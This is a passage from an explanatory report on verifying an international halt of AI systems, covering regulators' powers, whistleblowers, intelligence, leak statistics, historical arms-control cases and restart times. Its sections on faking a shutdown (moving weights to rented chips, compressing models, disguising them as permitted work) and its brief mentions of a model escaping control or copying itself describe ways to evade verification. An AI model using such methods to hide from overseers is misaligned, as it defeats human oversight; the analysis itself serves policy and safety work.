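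The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer and evaluate a model through its API or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also order at least one kind of halt, by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

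A developer that gives the Commission misleading information or refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The hypothetical company described earlier, which gained $30 million a day from internal use, would gain that much in 40 days.

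But these powers mainly concern the European market. A company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT during Italy's ban. Under the Act, a recall means getting a system back from the organizations using it, taking it out of service or disabling its use. This doesn't clearly cover use by a developer's own staff in another country. The Act's articles on general-purpose models also don't expressly allow the Commission to enter a data center and count the chips, so it would struggle to catch a false answer about internal use.

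The Commission has one advantage over an American or Chinese regulator, because the Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission could therefore put the same questions to an American developer and a Chinese one if both sell their models in Europe.

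## What can spies, interviews and whistleblowers add?

A company that secretly keeps using a halted model has to keep people quiet as well as disguise its records. Engineers load the model and keep it running, managers approve the chips it runs on, and staff see its answers. Any of them could tell an outsider something that meters and logs don't show, such as that a program logged as a weather model is really the halted model.

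The number of people who know about a violation depends on how the company cheats. In papers about leading models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, but keeping a finished model running takes far fewer people than developing it. Some users might not know they were using a halted model, because the company could rename it or have a permitted model pass difficult tasks to it. A company that hid a whole data center would also have to involve builders, chip suppliers, security guards and accountants. Running a halted model on a few chips at a declared site needs the fewest accomplices and is also hard to detect with instruments.

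Automation will probably shrink these numbers further. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, overseers and data center staff even if AI does all the engineering. They suggest developers could be required to train these AIs to refuse to help with a violation and to report it. A company could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

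### Three ways to learn from people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. None of these three needs new technology, so governments could start using them at short notice.

A whistleblower program gives staff a safe way to report a violation and a reason to do so. Reporting is hard to make safe if the state is helping to hide the violation, because it could watch employees' homes and tamper with their computers. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected party regularly send its relevant staff to a building near their office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away.

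Many employees know too little to recognize a violation. During a verifier's visit, employees could instead read the company's declarations about their own work on a closely supervised computer and say whether they were true. An engineer who had spent the month serving a supposedly halted model would notice if the declaration described different work. The two sides would agree beforehand what employees may reveal, so that the verifier couldn't use the visits to collect trade secrets.

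Paying whistleblowers could help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Rewards tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that the verifier could confirm independently. A rival government may object to such rewards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that they may look like paying citizens to defect. It adds that people working on a secret project might speak up without payment because they may fear the AI themselves.

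Baker and colleagues admit that these methods could all fail against a small, loyal and closely watched group. The inspected party could also omit the people who know from the list of relevant staff. The verifier could check the list against publications and social media, but very large suppliers have too many employees for everyone to visit.

Interviews are meant to get information from people who don't intend to reveal it. Colleagues who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other about who used which model and when. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviewing AI staff would be manageable, since MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. But interviews work only if people lie badly. Staff may also say little if an official from their own country is in the room,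 which Scher suggests as a way to prevent misconduct.

Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this. Suppose a polygraph flags 10 percent of honest people and 60 percent of liars. At an honest company with 2,000 researchers, it would flag about 200. If 50 of them were secretly using the halted model, it would flag about 225, and chance alone could easily account for the difference. Scher would still fund research into lie detection, because investigators can use even a weak signal to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie-detection technology because governments could abuse it.

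National intelligence is the only one of the three that doesn't need the inspected party's cooperation. It includes human intelligence (spies and informants), signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and cyber intelligence (information taken from computer systems). Scher and Thiergart thought human sources could begin contributing to verification in less than a year. RAND warns that AI companies' research insights can leak through conversations and visible screens. The name of a running model could leak the same way, so a source might not need access to the weights to learn it. A hacker who reached the system that assigns jobs to chips might learn more, although the inspected party could easily mistake the break-in for an attempt to steal the weights.

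The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, according to Baker and colleagues. But spying is adversarial, outsiders struggle to check its results, and its effectiveness against a secret AI project is unclear. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, warns that counterintelligence services may be able to use crime-prediction tools to work out where intelligence officers will operate. It also predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap and spread disinformation around the world, which would make it harder to tell a genuine leaked document from a fake.

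### How likely is a leak?

As a rough model, suppose N people know a secret and each independently leaks it at a rate of p per year. Over t years the group will produce Npt leaks on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−Npt). The result depends heavily on p, which is very hard to measure.

The best-known attempt is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did. The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran its PRISM surveillance program for about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. A rate of roughly 0.12 leaks a year gives a 50 percent chance of exposure in that time, and dividing by the agency's 30,000 staff gives a p of about 0.000004 per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld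 treatment from Black men with syphilis, gave almost the same figure. A scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, which involved 500 people and came out after six years, gave 0.000245, about 60 times as much.

The table shows the chance of at least one leak in a year under the simple model, using Grimes's lowest and highest rates and a rate of 0.0007, nearly three times his highest.

| People who know | p = 0.000004 | p = 0.000245 | p = 0.0007 |
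|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.8% | 39% | 75% |

With 1,000 people, the secret could be almost perfectly safe or have an even chance of coming out within a year. Grimes himself set the yearly rate for the whole group at 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ instead of Np. The two are nearly equal when Np is small, but his rate never exceeds one leak a year, so even an enormous group would have at most a 63 percent chance of exposure in its first year.

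Readers found a more serious error within days. nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that in some of Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. The mistake affected only the results for groups that shrink as members die or leave, and Grimes (2016) fixed the formula in *Correction* that March.

The correction didn't make p more certain. Another commenter objected that three such different cases couldn't yield a general value. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes the fullest case against the estimate. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which probably makes p too high, because the best-kept secrets are missing from the sample. He also counted everyone at the institution, which makes p too low. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew about PRISM, the rate would be about 0.0004,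 a hundred times higher. For Tuskegee, Grimes counted only the 25 years after penicillin became an effective treatment. Hagen would count all 40 years of the study, which would lower the rate from 0.0000042 to about 0.0000026.

Hagen's other main objection is that a leak may change nothing. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance before Snowden, but few people paid attention until he produced documents. This objection matters less for verifying a halt, because a whistleblower only has to give the verifier a good enough reason to inspect a particular server, not convince the public.

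The model also assumes that people decide independently whether to talk, though one arrest can frighten everyone. The value of p depends on what people stand to gain or lose by talking, so a verifier can try to raise it. If a good whistleblower program raised p tenfold from 0.000245, the chance of a leak from a group of 100 would rise from 2.4 to 22 percent a year.

The absence of leaks is weak evidence that a company has really halted its AI systems. Suppose a verifier thinks a company is equally likely to be honest or to be cheating with 1,000 people keeping the secret. After a year without a leak, the chance that it is cheating would fall from 50 to 44 percent at Grimes's highest leak rate, and would hardly change at his lowest.

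### The Soviet Union and Iraq

Two cases from the history of weapons control show how badly intelligence can fail in each direction.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. The treaty banned biological weapons but had no inspections, and the Soviet Union still ran the largest biological weapons program in history, much of it through Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible.

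In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the program. When British and American experts visited several of its sites in 1991, their hosts still denied everything. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and later testified to Congress. In a joint statement with Britain and the United States in September 1992, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research.

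The secret had therefore lasted 14 years, even though tens of thousands of people worked in the program. If 10,000 of them understood its purpose, one convincing defection in 14 years implies a p of about 0.000007, close to Grimes's lowest figures. A single case can't establish a rate, but it suggests that a state that controls travel and punishes disclosure can keep a very large secret longer than an AI halt is likely to last.

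Iraq was the opposite case. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US intelligence report, stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. United Nations inspectors returned in November and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding any stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government sent to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

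A presidential commission reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Nearly everything they believed about mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American analysts had received almost 100 reports based on his claims, which made the evidence look much stronger than it was. German intelligence held him and gave the Americans hardly any direct access.

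Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present and later couldn't prove it. Analysts who already expected deception took the gaps in its records as signs of a cover-up. A company that deleted an AI model without witnesses could face the same suspicion, and an informant who wanted a reward or a visa could make it worse.

### What do insiders risk?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to their own authorities. California's SB 53 bars the largest AI developers from retaliating against staff who manage critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to state or federal officials. Other employees in California have more general protection if they report a suspected violation of the law. Breaking a promise to a foreign government might not count as a violation unless legislators had written the halt into law.

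Reporting to a rival state is much riskier. US federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials to report a suspected crime, but not people who disclose them to foreign officials. Someone who steals trade secrets to benefit a foreign government can get up to 15 years in prison.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, and the European Commission runs an anonymous reporting channel. Both would help if the Commission had ordered a company to withdraw a model, but not necessarily if the United States and China had agreed on a halt between themselves.

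China appears to have no comparable general law. Its authorities pay for some tips about domestic offenses, up to 1 million yuan for serious market violations. But its counter-espionage law, which lawmakers broadened in 2023, covers passing on documents and data related to national security. Giving state secrets to foreigners can bring a life sentence, so few Chinese engineers would risk telling an American verifier that a supposedly halted model was still running. An agreement would have to commit both countries to legalizing reports to the verifier, and employees would have to believe that their governments would keep that commitment.

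Even contact with an auditor that the company has invited in can end in dismissal. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers after an internal investigation, and that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

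OpenAI said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly explain what they had shared. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in after the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

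The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But the researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly, and the messages could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who can't tell which conversations with an auditor are allowed may avoid talking to auditors at all. The agreed list of permitted disclosures that Baker and colleagues propose would reduce this uncertainty, provided both governments and the company signed it before anyone needed it.

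### Showing the evidence to others

A government may learn from a spy that its rival is cheating and still be unable to prove it to anyone else. Suppose the spy reports that a supposedly halted model ran in a certain building on Tuesday night, and that an engineer restarted it at 3 a.m. If 30 people knew the first fact, 20 knew the second and only 3 knew both, publishing both would leave the rival with 3 suspects. The government could leave out the details, but then other countries would have nothing to check. Publishing intercepted messages or stolen logs also shows the rival which channel to close.

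Other countries also have to consider that the accuser might be lying or mistaken. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intercepted conversations and Curveball's claims about mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. Council members couldn't question Curveball, and many remained unconvinced. A government that relies on an unnamed source to accuse a rival of secretly running an AI model should therefore expect doubt, even from its allies.

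Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries in an agreement could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating. That may reassure the smaller countries until one side accuses the other and they have to decide which to believe.

The usual solution is to use secret intelligence to decide where to look, then collect evidence that everyone can see. A government would give the verifier a location without saying how it got it, and inspectors would ask for the site's server records. They could ask about several other sites too, so that the request didn't reveal the source. If the tip was wrong, the inspectors would find nothing and the mistake would do little harm.

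Inspectors would need the right to inspect at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse, but according to Scher no country has used this right. He suggests that an AI agreement could have an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, approve such searches. Speed would matter more than it does for chemical weapons, because an operator can unload a model in minutes. Inspectors who arrived a day later would have to rely on what staff were willing to tell them and on records the operator couldn't quickly erase, such as those from the verifier's own network taps.

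## How could a shutdown be faked?

A side that wants to keep running a system it claims to have halted can move it somewhere the verifier isn't looking, shrink it, or pass it off as permitted work. Moving it can defeat a short-notice inspection, which works only if the inspectors go to the right building. Each method hides some kinds of evidence but not others.

### Moving the system elsewhere

The inspected party can switch off every chip it has declared but still run a copy of the weights on other chips. These might be in an undeclared building at home, in a friendly country or in a commercial cloud.

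The cheat loses no capability by moving its AI system, because the copy is identical. But the scale is limited to the chips the cheat could obtain without alerting anyone. A hidden data center at home also needs many accomplices. Renting chips needs far fewer, and the rental market is large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies can rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The 1,000 chips the hypothetical company needed for its researchers would be about one in 9,000 of those available to rent.

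If a cheat moves its AI work to an undeclared site, the meters and taps at declared sites will miss it, because they will correctly record a shutdown there. The verifier can still check sales records, look for signs of power use at the new site, and seek information from the people involved. If the cheat rents chips, the cloud provider's account records and the rental payments are also evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, though they expect cheats to respond by using shell companies.

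If a supposedly halted model is found running in a third country, the verifier also has to work out whom to blame. The cloud provider may not have known what its customer was running, and the customer may have acted without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations. They are best placed to notice a violation, and would look complicit if they failed to report it. The requirement works only in countries that have accepted it.

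### Running a smaller version

A cheat can also run a model on fewer chips by compressing it, training a smaller one to imitate it, or letting fewer people use it. For example, a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If the owner compresses each weight to half a byte, the model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on seven chips. Real systems need extra memory for work in progress, but compression still greatly reduces the number of chips needed.

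A rival could fake a shutdown by secretly running a compressed version of its model, a much smaller imitation, or the full model for fewer people. A handful of engineers could run any of these. Mild compression may reduce capability only slightly, while a much smaller imitation will probably do worst on the difficult tasks that made the original frightening. Keeping the full model for fewer people preserves its ability but reduces the total work it can do.

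A small system doesn't show up in satellite images or grid data, and rules that apply only above a certain size don't cover it. Sales records are also weaker evidence, because a few dozen missing chips could be a clerical error. But the people who use the system still know it exists. If inspectors find the model file, they can compare its weights with the original's to identify a compressed copy, but not a separate model trained to imitate the original.

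### Passing it off as permitted work

The cheat can instead leave the model on declared chips, under another name or inside a permitted job. This preserves the model's full capability and requires no new chips, but the cheat has to write false declarations and keep them consistent. If the verifier reruns samples of the declared work, the chips have to do that work as well as the secret work. Baker and colleagues point out that the declared work would then seem unnecessarily slow. If 100 chips take ten days to do a job that should take nine, a tenth of their time has gone elsewhere, equivalent to ten chips working full time.

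Satellites, site meters, location checks and chip counts cannot detect a well-disguised site, because they would show the same thing there as at an honest site. Network taps combined with recomputation are the most promising defense, since power sensors may be unable to distinguish one model from another. Staff who see both the declaration and the real work could also expose the fraud.

A cheat can't disguise a running model as permitted work during a full power-down, because no work is permitted. But better checks at declared sites give a cheat more reason to move the model to undeclared chips.

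### Searching for undeclared chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing.

New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

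A verifier starts the search for existing chips with sales records. Chipmakers and server builders know how many chips they sold and to whom, so the verifier can compare sales with declarations and ask about any difference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at MIRI, assumes that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through channels that left a record.

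Baker and colleagues would also follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. This would catch large diversions, but detecting small ones would take huge samples. To have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 hidden chips from a worldwide stock of 20 million, inspectors would have to trace about 60,000 chips.

Counting chips on site can reveal a shortfall that sales records don't show. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, but it gives investigators a specific discrepancy to ask about.

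Customs records can expose a similar gap between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, this gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs data can't reveal chips that a country makes itself, and Wasil and colleagues add that a country could also cheat by using older chips.

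Physical searches depend heavily on size. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty rates each method for checking another country, according to how many H100-equivalents are in one group:

| Method | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Partial | None | None |
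| Power monitoring | Strong | None | None | None |
| Supply and sales records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Black market monitoring | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Interviews and informants | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

These ratings are judgments, and some look generous. Sales records are unlikely to help inspectors find 16 chips that an owner has resold for cash, and running so few chips may involve too few people for a whistleblower to be likely. Inspectors also need a reason to suspect a particular building. Unusual power use can provide that reason at larger sites. The draft even considers inspecting every aluminum smelter, because smelters use enough electricity to hide a data center's consumption.

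Under the draft, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. During that time, officials could watch the building and search departing vehicles, which should stop anyone from removing racks of chips, but staff could still erase a model. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Unless the rules excluded the suspected country from the vote, either country could block an inspection of its own sites.

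### Smuggled and untraced chips

American export controls have created a large supply of chips whose sales records lead to the wrong owner or country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

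Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips combines two calculations. The first starts with indictments and press reports alleging that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI lowers that figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, then allows for chips that bypass those sellers, which gives about 700,000.

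The two results are close, but this is only mildly reassuring because both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of diverted computing power has come to light, with 25 percent as its central value. It based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same evidence would imply eight times as much smuggling if 10 percent has come to light as it would if 80 percent has.

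Other estimates have equally wide ranges. For 2024 alone, researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Part of their evidence was 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

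The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could declare them under an agreement. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so owners could come forward without admitting to a crime there. The draft treaty would encourage owners to declare their chips by paying for them or letting owners keep them at monitored sites. But if the government left some chips out of its declaration, inspectors could not tell from Nvidia's records. American rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and none of these estimates includes those chips.

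The problem extends beyond China. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It had traced just 15 percent of them to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary use, and governments could trace many that researchers with public data can't. Even so, a verifier would start with a margin of error hundreds of times larger than the 1,000 chips in the earlier example.

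### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining shows what can happen when a government orders a whole kind of computing to stop. Miners earn new bitcoins by running specialized computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles. The combined speed of these computers is called the hashrate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research center, had been estimating each country's share of the hashrate since 2019.

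| Month | China's measured share of the world's hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 (the ban) | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The figures from before the ban come from Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China’s Bitcoin mining exodus* and, for June, from CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022). The later figures come from Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Taken literally, the figures show that mining in China stopped completely for two months.

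Cambridge inferred miners' locations from their IP addresses, which identify internet connections and usually indicate a country. Most miners join pools, which combine their work and divide the rewards, and a pool can see each miner's IP address. A few pools sent Cambridge the percentage of their hashrate that came from each country. These pools handled only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and Cambridge acknowledges in its methodology that it assumed the rest was similarly distributed across countries.

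A miner in China could hide its location by connecting through a VPN or a server abroad. Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that Ireland and Germany together had over 9 percent of the hashrate in August, though there was little or no evidence that mining was growing there. The Cambridge researchers doubted that Chinese miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in the month before September. They thought it more likely that many had kept working behind foreign addresses all summer, then felt safe enough to connect through Chinese servers.

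Cambridge's own numbers support this explanation. They imply that the world's hashrate rose by about 16 exahashes per second between August and September, from 121 to 137, while China's measured hashrate rose by 30. (An exahash is a billion billion attempts at the puzzle.) Unless miners had shipped a great many machines back to China within weeks, much of the computing behind China's increase was already running there but had been counted as other countries'.

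Much of the shutdown was nevertheless real. The world's hashrate fell by 38 percent in June, roughly China's earlier share. That total is hard to fake because anyone can estimate it from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. The hashrate had almost fully recovered by December. Miners had moved many machines abroad, while other miners stayed in China and used small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity.

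Five years later, the ban still hasn't ended mining in China. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) ranks China third in the world, with 12.2 percent of the hashrate. That figure isn't directly comparable with Cambridge's because Hashrate Index uses a different method, which combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they use (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026).

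The false zero shows that evidence which is reliable in normal times can fail once people have a reason to hide. Miners usually have a reason to connect to a nearby server, because a distant one slows their connection and reduces their earnings. The ban made hiding worth the lost earnings, so the measurements became unreliable just when people most wanted them. Companies' network traffic, sales records and job titles could become misleading in the same way once an AI halt begins.

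An AI halt would be harder to check in several ways. The miners were hiding from their own government, which controlled the police and the power grid, whereas a government that cheated on an AI agreement would be helping to hide the chips. Miners also had to stay connected to a public network to earn anything, while people can use a secret AI model from inside the same building. Nobody publishes a worldwide total of AI computing that would show whether a reported shutdown had happened.

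Thousands of people own cryptocurrency mining machines, which work well alone. The best AI chips have fewer owners and need fast links to train a large model, which helps the verifier. This helps less with a halt in use than with a ban on training, because running an existing model takes far fewer linked chips.

### Would a small hidden remnant matter?

Critics of MIRI's proposal object that countries would cheat. MIRI replies that a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large project, because such a project would need many researchers and AI chips. A country considering cheating would also have to weigh penalties ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI concedes that a smaller effort might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

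MIRI, like Koopmanschap and Barten, expects the search to miss some chips. One MIRI researcher guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, and expected the number to fall as chips wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about these chips because they expect dangerous systems to need less computing over time. The two sides disagree mainly about how much useful capability a small number of chips can provide.

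How a training halt could be faked depends partly on how long a banned run would take. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By its estimates, 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach that limit in about 12 days, 100 would need about four months, and 16 would need two years. It would therefore require monitoring of groups larger than 16. If the halt is on using AI, the cheat doesn't have to wait, because the model already exists.

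The threat from hidden chips running an existing model depends on what the other side fears. If it fears that its rival's economy will pull ahead, 1,000 hidden chips hardly matter, because they could serve only a tiny fraction of the country's workers. If it fears faster AI research, the same chips could give 2,000 researchers 20 agents each, though experiments would need many more chips. For finding software flaws or planning an attack, 50 chips and a small team might be enough. If it fears that the model will escape human control, even one running copy could be dangerous.

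If inspectors keep new chips out of hidden sites, the number of working chips there falls as old ones fail, but better software increases what each remaining chip can do. Suppose 5 percent of hidden chips fail each year while the output per chip doubles each year. After two years, the hidden sites would produce 3.6 times as much as at the start (0.95² × 2²). Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability forever, and suggest using the delay to prepare defenses. Waiting to sign an agreement also makes the initial search harder, because new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

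MIRI's optimism is reasonable for a ban on large new projects but less convincing for a halt in the use of an existing model. The low end of its researcher's guess, 10,000 H100-equivalents, is still ten times what the hypothetical company needed. An owner could divide those chips among 100 buildings that no satellite would pick out.

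## How quickly could a halted system be restarted?

Even if a rival has hidden nothing and stopped every chip it owns, the other side is safe only until the rival decides to restart them. If the rival can get the system running again the same day and foreign governments need a week to notice and agree on a response, perfect proof of the halt is worth little.

Arms-control specialists call this interval breakout time. For an AI halt, it runs from the decision to break the halt until the forbidden capability is back in useful operation. A halt protects the other side only if:

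breakout time > time to detect the restart + time to respond

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar condition to a pause in AI development. The leading country has to discover that the follower is secretly advancing, and restart its own research, before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause. But both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so catching up would take 8.6 months if the cheating began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors who need ten months to uncover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

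Gan's follower still has to develop something, whereas a rival that has stopped using a feared model already has it and only has to turn it back on.

### From a dark building to a working model

Restarting takes the most work after a full power-down. In February 2026 a Microsoft data center in the western United States lost power. According to the *Azure status history*, generators were supplying 90 percent of the server racks about an hour and a half later, and all of them after three and a half hours. Servers also need the network and the storage system to finish starting. The network recovered as expected, but Microsoft Azure reports that only four of the six affected storage units did.

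Planned shutdowns give a better idea of how long a full restart takes. Data Center Dynamics' *How California's wildfires took down supercomputer* describes two power cuts that stopped Cori, a supercomputer in Berkeley. Each time, bringing everything back took six to eight hours after the power returned, with only a few people working on the machine itself. FASRC's *MGHPCC yearly shutdown* (2026) scheduled two days without power for Harvard's research computing group in June 2026, with full service due back at 5 p.m. on the day the power-up began. These totals presumably include restarting the cooling, for which separate figures are hard to find. Restarting the servers takes a small part of the time, since many can start at once. *Rev Up Compute Node Reboots* reports that engineers cut the average reboot time for a supercomputer's servers from 35.5 to 10.4 minutes.

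Loading the weights can be faster still. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If storage delivers 10 gigabytes per second, loading takes 100 seconds. The software also has to start its processes and prepare the calculations. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) measured a total start-up time of about 300 seconds for models with more than 400 billion weights, then made start-up up to 7.2 times faster.

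*Breaking the Ice* (2026) found that loading time rises in proportion to a model's size, so slow storage can make a restart take much longer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 16-gigabyte model took 201 seconds to start from a shared storage system, but only 11 seconds when a server still had the weights in its memory. If the 190-second difference was all spent fetching the weights, a terabyte would take over three hours at the same rate. A frontier developer would have much faster equipment. Yuan and colleagues used storage systems that ran at 20 and 50 gigabytes per second.

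If the only copy of the model is at another site, the operator has to send it over a network first. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) puts the minimum transfer time for a trillion-parameter model at 59 minutes over a link of 5 gigabits per second. That implies a file of about 2.2 terabytes, so the 1-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes over the same link.

It is harder to estimate how long staff and customers would take to return. A company that dismissed its engineers might need weeks to replace them, but one that kept them can resume as soon as its managers decide to, as OpenAI did when it ended its September pause after eleven days. Customers may take longer to come back, especially if they have signed contracts with a competitor, but a developer that wants the model for its own research doesn't need them.

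An operator could therefore reopen an API in moments, reload a model in minutes and probably restart a powered-down site within a working day, if all the equipment is still in place.

### When detection is fast but governments are slow

Power sensors can detect new activity within seconds, but if a halt can be undone in eight hours, the other government still has too little time to respond. Suppose an alarm reaches that government after five minutes, and officials then need three days to rule out a false alarm and choose a response. By then, the restarted system will have been running for more than two and a half days. An instant alarm would shorten that by only five minutes.

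How much this matters depends on what the system can do in that time. If the other side responds by restarting an equivalent system at home, which also takes eight hours, the violator gets a head start of about three days. A government that mainly fears falling behind in research or trade could probably accept that. The delay would be too long for a government that fears a cyberattack or a model that copies itself beyond anyone's control, because the harm might be complete while officials were still meeting.

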